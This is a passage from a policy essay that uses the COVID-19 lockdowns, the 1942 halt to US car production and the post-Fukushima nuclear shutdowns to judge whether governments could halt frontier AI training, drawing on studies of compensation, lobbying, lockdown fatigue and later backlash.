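Governments also paid many of the people they stopped from working. Britain's budget of March 11 included £7 billion of support, on the assumption that the virus would disrupt supply briefly. On March 20, the day Johnson ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to close, the finance minister announced that the state would pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had sent them home, up to £2,500 a month each. Officials had designed this "furlough" scheme in 48 hours and consulted employers and trade unions about its terms. Employers claimed for 3.8 million jobs in its first four days, and for 9.6 million by the time Nickson and colleagues wrote. Grants for the self-employed and state-backed business loans brought the package's total cost to more than £100 billion by early June, nearly 5% of a year's GDP.

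The American package was larger. The CARES Act, which President Trump signed on March 27 after the Senate had passed it 96 to 0, provided about $2.2 trillion. It gave most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and set aside $349 billion for small-business loans that the government would forgive if the businesses kept paying their staff. In October 2020, the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* put worldwide support at $11.7 trillion, close to 12% of global GDP. About half was extra spending and forgone taxes. The rest was loans, guarantees and state investments, much of which governments could hope to recover.

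Compensating people for a closure differs from overriding their interests, because it leaves them with a reason to resist only over the losses it doesn't cover. A British waiter who earned £2,000 a month before tax received £1,600 through the furlough scheme when the restaurant closed, so the government overrode an interest worth £400 a month. Owners did worse because they still had to pay rent and repay their loans, so the government overrode more of their interests. The lockdowns are good evidence that rich governments can borrow enough to make a very large closure tolerable, but weaker evidence that governments can defeat a large industry without compensating it.

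The sums were also much larger than the losses the orders caused. The CARES Act came to roughly a tenth of annual American GDP, while the orders alone, by the estimate given earlier, removed at most 4.5% of one quarter's output, or about 1% of a year's. Much of the money went to hospitals, state governments, and people and firms that had lost income through voluntary distancing, so not all of it should be counted as payment for accepting the closures. But because of the aid, few organized groups had to face the closures without help.

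Compensation also helps explain why the planners of 2006 misjudged what was feasible. Inglesby and colleagues worried that lost wages would make even home quarantine unacceptable to many workers. They were right that workers could not bear such losses but did not foresee that governments would cover most of them. A similar scheme would work less well for a halt to AI. Paying the salaries of staff who train new models would be cheap, but most of the loss would fall on investors who expect large future profits, and a wage subsidy would not compensate them.

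### Which causes were necessary?

Neither Report 9 nor generous compensation was necessary for imposing a lockdown, because at least one government locked down without each. Italy locked down before Report 9 was published and eight days before the country's first large support package. India's government ordered 1.3 billion people to stay home on March 24, with about four hours' notice. The relief package it announced two days later was worth less than 1% of GDP, and large numbers of migrant workers walked home from the cities because they had lost their income.

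Help for workers may still have been necessary to keep a lockdown in force in a rich democracy. No such country closed most of its shops and restaurants for months without helping their workers, so this can't be tested directly. The effect of expecting a short closure is also hard to test, because few leaders told the public in March 2020 to prepare for a year of closure.

Imitation cannot explain the first lockdown, in Wuhan. When Italy became the first democracy to lock down, its hospitals were already failing and it had only authoritarian China's example to follow. Governments that locked down later with few deaths at home, such as New Zealand's, had seen both Italy's disaster and its response. They may well have needed a foreign example, as Ferguson's account suggests Britain did.

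The only condition common to all the national lockdowns of early 2020 seems to have been the government's belief that mass illness was weeks away. That belief was not enough to produce a lockdown. Leaders in Sweden and Japan saw the same forecasts and the same pictures from Lombardy, and had the means to compensate people, but they relied mainly on voluntary measures.

The lockdown argument's second premise, that governments acted within weeks because they perceived an emergency, is therefore right but incomplete. Most rich countries' governments also had a recent example to copy and money to soften the losses. The first government to halt frontier AI would have no such example. It would be closer to Italy's position than to Britain's, and Italy acted only when its hospitals were already overwhelmed.

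## Did economic weight decide which industries were closed?

In 2020, some industries in each country stopped while others kept working, and all of them faced the same emergency and the same officials. If economic size protects an industry, large industries should have stayed open more often than small ones with a similar risk of infection.

### What the essential lists covered

In the United States, governors issued most of the closure orders and had to decide which workers to exempt. To help them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects networks, power grids and similar systems, published a list of essential workers on March 19, 2020. CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020) was meant to be "overly inclusive". CISA (2020) stressed in its press release that the list imposed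 no mandates on states or companies.

The list covered the industries that most resemble frontier AI. It included data center operators, cloud computing workers, and suppliers of semiconductors for critical infrastructure. It also included telephone and internet companies, and defense contractors and their software engineers. Restaurants were included only for carry-out, delivery and quick service.

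On March 20, Neuffer (2020), the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked CISA to broaden the chip industry's exemption to include research, design, manufacturing and the construction of new chip factories. Neuffer argued that every other sector on the list depended on chips, as did the armed forces. Eight days later, CISA's second version added semiconductor manufacturing by name, along with designers and builders of computing infrastructure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Assessment of CISA "Memorandum on identification of essential critical infrastructure workers"* (2020).

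Defense contractors had help from inside the government. On March 20, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told them that their work was essential if it supported the development, production, testing or fielding of military systems, a test described in Clark Hill's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Identifies Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. *Partnering With the U.S. Defense Industrial Base to Combat COVID-19* (Andrews, 2020) reports that Pentagon officials had held four conference calls with defense trade associations that week. The Pentagon also raised the share of costs it pays large contractors while work is in progress from 80% to 90%.

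Italy's rules were stricter and had legal force. On March 22, a decree from the Italian Council of Ministers (2020) suspended all industrial and commercial production except listed activities. The list included all information and communication services and all scientific research and development. Aerospace, defense and other "activities of strategic importance for the national economy" could continue with the approval of the local prefect, the central government's representative in each province. Chip factories were not on the list, so to stay open they had to qualify another way, for instance as strategic activities or as suppliers to a listed industry.

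Defense production, telecommunications and data centers could therefore keep working in both countries, as could chip factories in the United States, at least where states followed CISA's advice. California, for example, adopted the federal list in full. This considerably weakens the analogy with AI, because the roughly one-fifth of GDP that governments closed included very little of the high-technology and military industry that AI belongs to.

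Governments may still have been able to close those industries. Data centers have few people on site, so closing them would hardly have slowed the virus, and hospitals and people working from home depended on them. Either reason would have been enough to keep them open even if their owners had no political influence. Dependence would be a weaker reason to exempt AI training, since people could keep using existing models. But officials in 2020 did not separate running existing systems from developing new ones. Lord's test covered development, and Italy's list covered research.

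Economic size explains little about which businesses were on the lists of essential industries. Coffin makers were on Italy's list, and CISA added them to the second version of the American one. Restaurants and bars contribute more to American GDP than chip factories do, yet nearly every state closed their dining rooms. Officials seem to have based their decisions mainly on what other people could not do without and where customers crowded together.

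### Manufacturers in Lombardy

Italian manufacturing is a better test of whether size protects an industry. Factories were a large part of the economy, their workers could infect one another, and they had a powerful lobby in Confindustria, the national employers' federation. Lombardy alone produces about 21% of Italy's GDP.

Italy found its first locally transmitted case on February 21, in the Lombard province of Lodi, and quickly sealed off ten towns there. Two days later, doctors confirmed cases in Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, two industrial towns near Bergamo. On February 27, Confindustria Bergamo told foreign customers in *A Message to Our Partners* (2020) that its 1,200 member companies were all operating as usual and that extensive testing gave a "misleading sensation" of high infection rates. In the first days of March, Italy's public health institute recommended sealing off Alzano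 and Nembro too. Soldiers and police were ready, but the government did not close the towns until it locked down all of Lombardy on the night of March 7. Deaths in Bergamo province that month were 571% above the average of the previous five years, according to the Associated Press article *Prosecutors question Italy's Conte over slow virus lockdowns*.

People who were there disagree about whether business pressure caused the delay. In *Many failures combined to unleash death on Italy's Lombardy* (Winfield, 2020), unions and several mayors said that Confindustria had pressed very hard against closures. Radio Popolare's *The Italian Job*, an opinion piece, argues that the prosecutors' investigation exposed heavy pressure from some large employers. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Bergamo's mayor, Giorgio Gori, said local business owners had expressed worries but had never pressed for the towns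 to stay open. Gori had reason to play down any pressure, because he had at first supported Confindustria's campaign. The delay may also have happened because the national and regional governments each thought the other should act.

In 2023 a court cleared the former prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, and the former health minister of criminal responsibility. The judges found no sign that Conte had known about the situation in the two towns before March 2, according to ANSA's *Immediate red zone extension wd have been unreasonable* (2023). The Local's *Italy’s ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023) reports that they also found no evidence linking the deaths to the lack of a closure. The ruling concerned criminal guilt, and ministers could have hesitated over the cost to industry without committing a crime.

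Even if business pressure explains the whole delay after the institute's recommendation, it kept the two towns open for less than a week longer. That is a long time in an epidemic, since cases that double every three days roughly triple in five. Manufacturers benefited more from the terms of the regional lockdown, which let people travel to work, than from the delay. The area produces nearly half of Italy's crude steel, and S&P Global (2020) reported on March 9 that the mills were still running inside the closed zone. Some workers went on strike because they thought their employers were risking their health.

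By March 26, Italy had become the first Western developed country to idle most of its industry, according to *In drastic move, Italy shuts most factories to halt virus* (Barry, 2020). The tire maker Pirelli, the eyewear maker Luxottica and hundreds of thousands of other companies had to stop. The government went ahead despite a warning from the industry lobby Confindustria that the closures would cost €70 billion to €100 billion a month. Italy's GDP was about €150 billion a month, so that meant losing about half to two-thirds of national output. The estimate was probably too high, given that France's statisticians put the loss there at about 35% under a somewhat looser lockdown.

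Confindustria also failed to control the details of the list of essential industries. The largest union confederation complained that the first version counted 57% of the workforce as essential. The unions then won cuts to the list that affected call centers and makers of plastic packaging, paper and chemicals. Later that spring, the employers' federations of four northern regions called for a quick restart, pointing out that their regions produced 45% of Italy's GDP, according to Confindustria Lombardia's *Le 4 Confindustrie del Nord*. The general reopening began only on May 4.

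Italy closed most of its shops on March 11 and its factories about two weeks later, when it had more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. The factory closures are the best evidence from the pandemic against a strict size threshold above which an industry can't be halted. The delay gives some support to a graded version of the claim, that halting a larger industry takes a graver emergency. But more strangers meet in shops than in factories, so the order may reflect infection risk as well as industrial influence.

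### Lobbying over the American lists

American companies mostly lobbied for exemptions rather than against the closures themselves. *What makes a business essential?* (Natter, 2020) describes coal companies, gun makers and battery makers competing for a place on CISA's list. CISA left coal and guns off the first version, then added both after their trade groups complained. It also added laundromats after a supplier of laundry machines hired a lobbyist close to President Trump to seek their inclusion. The Brookings Institution estimated that by mid-April the list covered as many as 62 million of the 152 million workers on American payrolls.

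Many of the industries that lobbied successfully to stay open were small. Laundromats contribute almost nothing to GDP, but they had a plausible argument and someone to make it to the right official. Other lobbies failed, or succeeded only in some states. Vape shops stayed off the federal list. New Jersey let gun shops reopen after the National Rifle Association sued, while New York kept them closed and let liquor stores open. Massachusetts closed recreational marijuana shops, but Michigan did not.

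These stories show that companies asked and that officials often agreed, but officials might have made the same decisions without being asked. To look for a more general pattern, Crosson and Parinandi (2021), in *Essential or Expedient?*, compared governors' first lockdown orders with the industries that had donated to their election campaigns. An industry that had donated was roughly 10% more likely to receive essential status, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Crosson and Parinandi tentatively suggest about 250 such cases across the country.

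One possible explanation is that truly essential industries also donate more. Crosson and Parinandi therefore looked separately at states whose orders cited CISA's list and states whose orders did not, and found the same pattern in both. Governors did not seem to favor industries that had supported only them, or to punish those that had backed an opponent. This looks more like a general advantage for politically active industries than repayment. Donations may still partly reflect size, because an industry that matters to a state's economy has more reason to donate there. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and an effect of 10% is much too small to decide most cases.

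### When governors acted

If economic weight held governments back, states with more to lose should have closed later. Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Politics*, recorded when each of the 50 states announced five measures: limits on gatherings, school closures, restaurant restrictions, closures of non-essential businesses, and stay-at-home orders. They estimated what affected how likely a governor was to announce a measure on a given day between February 26 and March 23.

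The governor's party mattered most. On any given day, Republican governors were 49.7% less likely than Democratic ones to announce a given measure (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%), which delayed each measure by about two days on average. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for Trump's share of the state's vote, Fox News viewership and many other factors. *The Politics of Pandemics* also found that Democratic governors issued stay-at-home orders sooner.

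Other factors made less difference. Sparsely populated states acted about a day later than densely populated ones. A state with 4 confirmed cases acted less than half a day later than one with 426. State GDP per person had no statistically significant effect on how likely a governor was to act. *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn*, a later study by Adolph, Amano and colleagues, also found no evidence that differences between state economies influenced when governors began to ease the rules.

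GDP per person tests the threshold claim only indirectly, because it measures how rich a state is, not which industries it depends on. The 2020 study included the share of jobs that depend on tourism in one version of its analysis, but only to check that the party difference remained, and it does not report whether tourism itself delayed closures. The dates suggest that any delay was short. Florida, Hawaii and Nevada, which all rely heavily on visitors, had restricted restaurants by March 23, as had 39 other states. By April 6, every state but South Dakota had done so, while only 30 had closed non-essential businesses in general.

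### How size becomes political power

Political scientists have an explanation for why size alone protects an industry so poorly. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a political version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which policymakers race to learn what harm AI does before the industry becomes strong enough to block them. But market power does not turn into political power in direct proportion. An industry must first be organized to act on what it wants. Its influence then depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it can spend, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections.

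Callander does not test this theory on the lockdowns, but it fits them fairly well. It builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose avoiding a closure is worth $10 billion to an industry. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $2 billion and could sensibly pay for the whole lobbying campaign alone. If it has 500,000 restaurants, each gains $20,000 whether or not it contributes, so most owners will leave the lobbying to others.

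Restaurants had millions of workers, locations in every electoral district and wide public sympathy, but they lacked money and close organization. Governors closed their dining rooms within days. Infection risk would probably have led governors to do this even if the industry had been rich and well organized, so restaurants are weak evidence for the theory. They are also a poor guide to how hard it would be to close an industry with the opposite strengths.

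AI developers have those strengths. A few extremely rich companies do most of the frontier training, and their customers include government agencies and armed forces. They employ few people directly, but the businesses that build their data centers and supply their power and chips employ many more. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its biggest firms to become the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections. For an industry like this, stock-market value may be a better guide to political strength than GDP share, because it shows how much the owners stand to lose and can spend.

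Rich and well-organized industries can still lose. Confindustria had money, members and access to ministers, but it faced well-organized unions whose members were afraid of dying at work. Olson advised weighing the interest groups on both sides of a question. AI companies would probably be harder to stop than restaurants, but how much harder depends on who organizes against them, not just on their size.

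Exemptions may be a greater obstacle to an AI halt than outright refusal. One day after CISA's list appeared, the Pentagon told its contractors that development work could continue, and it would have at least as much reason to protect AI projects it considered important in a military competition. A lockdown could still work with thousands of factories exempt because it reduced the total number of contacts between people, but a single exempt developer with enough chips could train the model that a halt was supposed to prevent.

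## How long did the emergency outweigh the economic cost?

Under most proposals to halt frontier AI, the halt would last for years, until researchers know how to make more capable models safe. The Future of Life Institute asked for only six months in its well-known open letter of March 2023, but even that is longer than most lockdowns lasted without a break.

### Reopening and closing again

American governors began to reopen their states before the first wave had ended. On April 16, 2020, the White House advised states to wait for a 14-day decline in cases or in the share of positive tests. Georgia let gyms and hair salons open eight days later without waiting for such a decline, and even President Trump, who wanted a quick reopening, said this was too soon. By May 20, two months after California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order, every state had lifted some restrictions, though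 COVID-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day.

Goolsbee and Syverson found that reopening brought back little business at first, so governors who hoped to restore the economy by reopening mostly could not. But it did let some owners trade again, as they had been pressing to do.

Governments also closed businesses more than once. Texas and Florida shut their bars again in late June 2020. England had three national lockdowns, which together kept non-essential shops closed for about 30 weeks between March 2020 and April 2021. The last restrictions anywhere in the United Kingdom ended in May 2022, according to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*.

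England's third lockdown is in one way a better precedent for a long halt than its first. In March 2020, ministers could hope the closures would be short and could only guess at the cost. By January 2021, they had seen GDP fall by a fifth in one quarter, and they still closed the shops again. This was easier because vaccination had begun, so they could promise an end, and because businesses had learned to trade online or at a distance, so GDP fell by less than 2% in the first quarter of 2021. Governments that halted AI could promise an end only if they could say what evidence of safety would be enough.

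Voters did not reliably punish leaders for long closures. Melbourne spent about 260 days in lockdown over six periods, and the state government responsible won re-election comfortably in November 2022. Florida's governor, who had reopened early and campaigned on it, won easily the same month. Elections depend on many issues, so neither result is strong evidence about lockdowns alone, but together they make it hard to argue that a closure of several months is politically impossible in a democracy.

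### Lockdown fatigue

People often say that the lockdowns ended because of "fatigue", a word that covers several changes that need not happen together. People may obey an order less, the order may save fewer lives even when they obey it, or voters may stop supporting it.

Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, studied how lockdowns affected deaths in 152 countries up to the end of 2020. They measured strictness with an Oxford index that scores each government's rules from 0 to 100. A large tightening of the rules (one standard deviation on the index) lowered deaths by as much as 75% over 60 days, compared with what they projected without it. After a country had spent 120 days, continuous or not, under a strict lockdown (a score of 70 or more), tightening the rules reduced deaths significantly less than it had at the start.

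Disobedience seems to explain only part of this. Stricter rules still reduced travel to workplaces after 120 days, and the effect was not significantly smaller than before. But the same fall in travel now prevented fewer deaths. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that people had also become careless in ways that travel data do not show, such as wearing masks less. They acknowledge that better treatment and testing may also have made lockdowns less necessary, which could explain the decline even if people had not tired of them.

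*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124 to compare behavior over time under rules of the same strictness. Five to six months after a country's first compulsory measure, people's avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. It then recovered slightly, to 0.54 points below the starting level. Avoidance of shops and leisure venues followed the same pattern. Mask wearing, which was easier to keep up, rose by almost a full point over the whole period.

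Petherick and colleagues do not claim to know why distancing declined, though there is some experimental evidence that weariness was one cause. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, researchers made some of 1,584 participants feel demotivated, and those participants then said they were less willing to follow health advice. Other estimates of the decline are steeper. *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* describes people moving about more the longer an order lasted, and suggests that governments may need to reinforce long lockdowns.

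Very little of this applies to AI. A halt to training would require nothing of most people, so they could not tire of complying. It would depend on the compliance of a few companies, whose temptation to break the rules would probably grow each year as better chips and training methods made a forbidden model cheaper to build.

A halt would also need public support for as long as it lasted. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people judged hypothetical lockdowns. Making a lockdown longer reduced their acceptance much more than making it more extensive. A halt to AI training would be narrow but very long, which seems to be the less acceptable combination. But the Germans were judging limits on their own lives, and might mind a long restriction on someone else's data center much less.

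Public support for most measures rose and fell roughly in line with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, rather than simply declining over time. Adherence stayed mostly stable. These findings come from *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study that followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. They are encouraging for anyone who wants a long AI halt, as long as people continue to see the danger. But if the halt works, a year without any AI disaster would look to many voters like evidence that there had been nothing to fear.

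### The end of zero-COVID

China kept up its emergency measures for almost three years, longer than any other large country. Under its "zero-COVID" policy, officials tried to end every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. For most of 2020 and 2021 this was fairly cheap, because outbreaks were small and people outside the affected areas lived almost normally. The economy grew by more than 8% in 2021.

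The Omicron variant, which spread much faster, made the policy far more expensive. Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, spent about two months in lockdown in the spring of 2022. The national economy grew 3% that year, against an official target of around 5.5%. Local governments had to pay for constant testing while their income from land sales was collapsing.

In late November, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied, and within days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of its rules, with little preparation. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Several outside estimates of the full toll exceed a million.

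The economy and the protests do not fully explain why the policy ended. The government had begun to loosen its rules on November 11, before the fire. By the end of the month it was recording about 40,000 infections a day, so zero-COVID was failing to contain the virus while its costs rose. But the government gave up the policy just as the danger to its people was about to peak, and it faced no election. Other pressures can evidently outweigh a perceived emergency even in a state with very strong powers of control.

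Zero-COVID lasted while its burden fell on a few places at a time, and collapsed within a year of becoming a burden on the whole country. The earlier years are more relevant to AI, because a halt that left existing models in use would be closer to that lighter burden, at least for the general public.

### Courts and legislatures

After the emergency, many American politicians tried to make such restrictions harder to repeat. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited public health powers, according to KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*. Legislators had proposed such laws in all 50 states, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). The effort continued after the pandemic, with at least 15 new laws, in states such as Alabama,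 Virginia and Louisiana, that restrict officials' power to declare a health emergency, according to WVTF's *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses* (2026). Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, thinks the country is now "in a much weaker position" to handle a health emergency (BTPM, 2026).

Courts did less. Michelle Mello, Wendy Parmet and David Jiang collected 112 decisions against public health measures for *Judicial Decisions Constraining Public Health Powers During COVID-19*. Mello says in Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) that such defeats were "relatively unusual" but could still limit what officials do in the next emergency. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* similarly reports that most state courts continued to read health powers broadly,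 though the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin ruled that officials had exceeded the authority their legislatures gave them. The Wisconsin ruling ended the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and some bars filled up the same night.

The US Supreme Court changed direction that November, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. It blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services because, in its view, the state had treated worship more harshly than comparable secular activities. Later it used the "major questions" doctrine against federal pandemic rules. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Court has since applied it in other fields, including environmental law.

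Few of the new state laws would affect a halt to AI, which would rely on federal powers over trade and national security. The major questions doctrine might, and it is one of the few legal rules under which an industry's economic size counts in its favor. The larger the industry, the easier it is for its lawyers to argue that an agency acting under a vague old statute has overstepped. But the doctrine only requires Congress to authorize the action clearly, so a halt that Congress had voted for would satisfy it, whatever AI's share of GDP.

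### How people judge the lockdowns now

The backlash was stronger in the legislatures than among the public. *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 9,593 American adults from October 2024. Looking back on restrictions in their own area, 62% thought they had been about right (44%) or would have wanted more (18%), while 38% would have wanted fewer.

However, 62% of Republicans thought there should have been fewer restrictions, compared with 15% of Democrats. Most people in both parties had agreed with the closures at first, but Republicans' approval of public health officials then fell by 58 percentage points in less than two years. This partisan split helps explain why so many states changed their laws, since a view held by a minority of the country can be held by a large majority of the voters who matter to a Republican legislator.

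Opinion of business closures may have softened since. In March 2025, YouGov found that 47% of Americans thought closing non-essential businesses had been the right decision, up from 40% a year earlier, while 34% thought it had been the wrong one. With 1,134 respondents, that rise is only slightly larger than chance might produce. Majorities said they would favor compulsory masks, remote schooling and a ban on large indoor events in another serious pandemic, but respondents give up nothing by supporting restrictions in a hypothetical one. Business closures remained less popular than almost any milder measure.

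Hallett, the chair of Britain's public inquiry, concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cited modeling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) records that she rejected the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down at all. But she also found that none of them had a strategy for leaving the lockdown when they entered it, and that they had not looked hard enough at how it would affect schoolchildren and vulnerable people. She wants future governments to prepare well enough that they never need another lockdown.

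The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee are much more critical in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that governments adopted measures whose value planners had doubted before the pandemic, gave too little thought to the costs, and treated reasonable dissent as dangerous. Their most disputed evidence is a comparison of American states. Democratic states generally kept stricter rules for longer but had about the same death rates as Republican states before vaccines arrived.

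Critics in public health replied that such a comparison can hide a real benefit. The virus reached New York and New Jersey early, and many people there caught it before any order was in force. People in states with loose rules also kept their distance voluntarily, which reduces the difference orders could make. Goldstein and colleagues' finding that stricter rules initially saved many lives also weighs against the book's more skeptical reading. The dispute over whether the lockdowns were wise also affects whether another would be feasible. Liberal newspapers gave the book serious attention, and a future government that asked for emergency powers would face doubts from people who supported the closures in 2020.

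### Does one halt make the next one easier?

In mid-2026 the AI researcher Katja Grace argued for pausing AI as soon as possible. She thinks an early pause is at least as likely to make later pauses easier as to use up society's tolerance for them, which is the worry of people who want to wait for the moment of greatest danger. In her view, doing something once is generally "extremely helpful" for doing it again. Many people, she argues, don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and a first one would show them otherwise. It would also leave in place the means to carry out a second.

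One commenter offered the pandemic as a counterexample, arguing that repetition helps only if people believe the first attempt was effective and fair. The politics of the lockdowns, the commenter said, may have left societies less prepared than they were in 2020, because opponents have had years to organize. Another commenter replied that a pause would barely affect daily life, and that people would react to the next virus according to how dangerous it was and would remember how to adapt.

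Grace's principle held up well while the pandemic lasted. England's second and third lockdowns reused the regulations, wage scheme and public habits of the first, and ministers already knew that a democracy could impose a lockdown. After the pandemic, the commenter's worry proved right in much of the United States, where legislators dismantled some of the machinery for imposing lockdowns. A first halt of AI would probably make a second easier within the next year or two, but its effect after ten years would depend on how people remembered it.

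The point about daily life is a good one, but it addresses only one source of backlash. A halt would hit investors and AI companies hard, and if nothing bad had happened, they could easily argue that it was unnecessary. Another participant in the debate, who put the chances at about even, warned that pausing while the risk was still low could discredit the idea. One thought a pause had no chance without agreed conditions for lifting it, and another feared that a regulator created to stop a technology would never have a reason to let it resume. Hallett found that Britain's governments entered lockdown without an exit strategy, which suggests that these concerns about how a pause would end are reasonable.

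Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, builds on Grace's case and argues that international agreement, already hard to reach, will be harder once AI can match people. This is close to Barnett's account of growing dependence. The lockdowns can't show whether an industry becomes harder to halt as it becomes more valuable, because the restaurants and factories that governments closed in January 2021 were no more valuable than they had been a year before.

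The lockdowns already feature in arguments over AI. In September 2026, Gary Bauer, a conservative activist, asked in The Patriot Post whether alarm about AI was "this election year's COVID". He accepts that the virus was serious and that AI has dangers, but claims that Democratic governors used the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy before the 2020 election, and that opponents of data centers now hope to crash it before the midterms. His account omits that all but one of the 26 states with Republican governors had also restricted restaurants by early April 2020.

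Bauer's argument can persuade readers who remember 2020 as a time when officials exaggerated a danger for their own ends, even if they have not examined any forecast about AI. In Pew's survey, 80% of Republicans said the news media had exaggerated the risks of COVID-19, though this figure does not measure their view of officials. People could therefore resist a halt to AI because of the lockdowns, even if the halt closed no shops.

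## Do other halts of large industries point the same way?

The lockdowns combined a frightening disease, closures in most countries at once, heavy government borrowing and a general expectation that businesses would reopen within months. We can't tell from one case which of these made the closures possible, but four older cases happened under different conditions. The United States stopped making civilian cars in 1942 because of a war. Japan and Germany shut nuclear plants after an accident in Japan, and European governments blocked genetically modified crops before there was much of an industry to close. In 2008, by contrast, governments responded to an emergency by rescuing the banks.

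### American cars in 1942

The American car industry employed 516,062 people in 1940 and sold 3.7 million cars, according to *Arsenal in Transition*, a study by the Washington defense think tank CSBA. No other civilian industry used as much steel, rubber or plate glass. Consumers spent $2.83 billion on motor vehicles and parts that year, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Personal consumption expenditures*. That was a little under 3% of GDP, but it includes the work of steel mills and dealers, so the carmakers' own share was probably smaller.

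After Germany invaded France in May 1940, the US government spent a year and a half trying to persuade carmakers to switch to military work. They were reluctant because car sales were recovering from the Depression and weapons contracts required tools and factories that would have little use after the war. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the government's production office, proposed that carmakers cut output by 20% for six months. Most agreed, partly because the cut was measured against a year of record production and would hardly reduce their sales. A rival agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's staff, and after much argument the government ordered a cut of 43%. Carmakers had warned that arbitrary cuts would cause widespread unemployment.

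After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, Congress gave President Roosevelt broad powers over industry. In January, the new War Production Board decided at its first meeting to end passenger car production once carmakers filled their quotas for that month. *Victory* (1942), a bulletin of the government's Office for Emergency Management, gives that last quota as 204,848 cars, which let companies use up parts they had already made. Production was due to end about eight weeks after the attack. By July, about 95% of the industry was doing defense work, according to CSBA.

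When the carmakers stopped selling to consumers, the government became a bigger customer. The carmakers already held about $4.5 billion in military orders, and the government planned to add $5 billion more. The total was over three times what consumers had spent on cars and parts in 1940.

Workers and dealers did worse. A quarter of the industry's facilities were too specialized for war work and half needed extensive retooling, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion* (1942). A union leader said in February that 300,000 people in Michigan were out of work during the changeover. Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million to help displaced workers, according to *War Industries*, a wire report. The country's 44,000 dealers had 9% as many cars to sell as the year before, according to Time's *Autos New Cars for Sale* (1942). In May, Congress passed a law to help dealers in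 rationed goods. According to Judge Strum's summary in a later case, it allowed a federal lender to buy their stock or lend against it. On appeal, Judge Waller agreed that the law authorized these purchases and loans but did not require them.

The halt lasted almost three and a half years. The War Production Board let production resume from July 1, 1945, according to the Evening Post's *Resuming in July* (1945), and Ford's first postwar car left the assembly line two days later.

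A drop in spending on motor vehicles took 3.76 percentage points off the growth of consumer spending in 1942, according to FRED. Yet real GDP grew by nearly 19% that year, because the government moved the industry's workers and many of its machines into war production. This supports Yglesias's point that a shrinking industry's workers and materials can be used elsewhere, though in this case it was a world war that created the other use. AI companies would have a partial equivalent during a halt, since they could use their training chips to run existing models, but no customer has promised them three times their old revenue for doing so.

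The 1942 halt also suggests that rivalry does not always protect an industry. *Conversion* urged Americans to accept the disruption because their enemies were ahead. It estimated that Germany had produced at least $25 billion of war goods in 1941 with a national income of about $40 billion, while the United States had produced $15 billion with an income of nearly $100 billion. Civilian cars took steel and labor away from the contest with those enemies. Many officials expect frontier AI to help win the next such contest, so the same motive would lead them to train more models.

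### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. The country had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident most did not get permission to restart. The last one stopped in May 2012, although the government never ordered all of them to close. Two reactors then ran for just over a year, but otherwise Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

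Japan's utilities replaced the lost nuclear power by burning more imported gas, oil and coal. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in 2013, or 0.7% of GDP, and customers paid much of it through higher bills. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted and the government was promoting nuclear power again.

Japan's halt was easier to impose because officials only had to withhold permission. If a government required a permit for each large training run, it could stop frontier AI the same way, without passing a new law during a crisis.

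Germany closed its nuclear power plants without having had an accident. Its 17 reactors had supplied about a quarter of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. Within days of the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government took the seven oldest offline. A law that August closed those and an eighth permanently and required the rest to close in stages by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia had cut off most of its gas after invading Ukraine.

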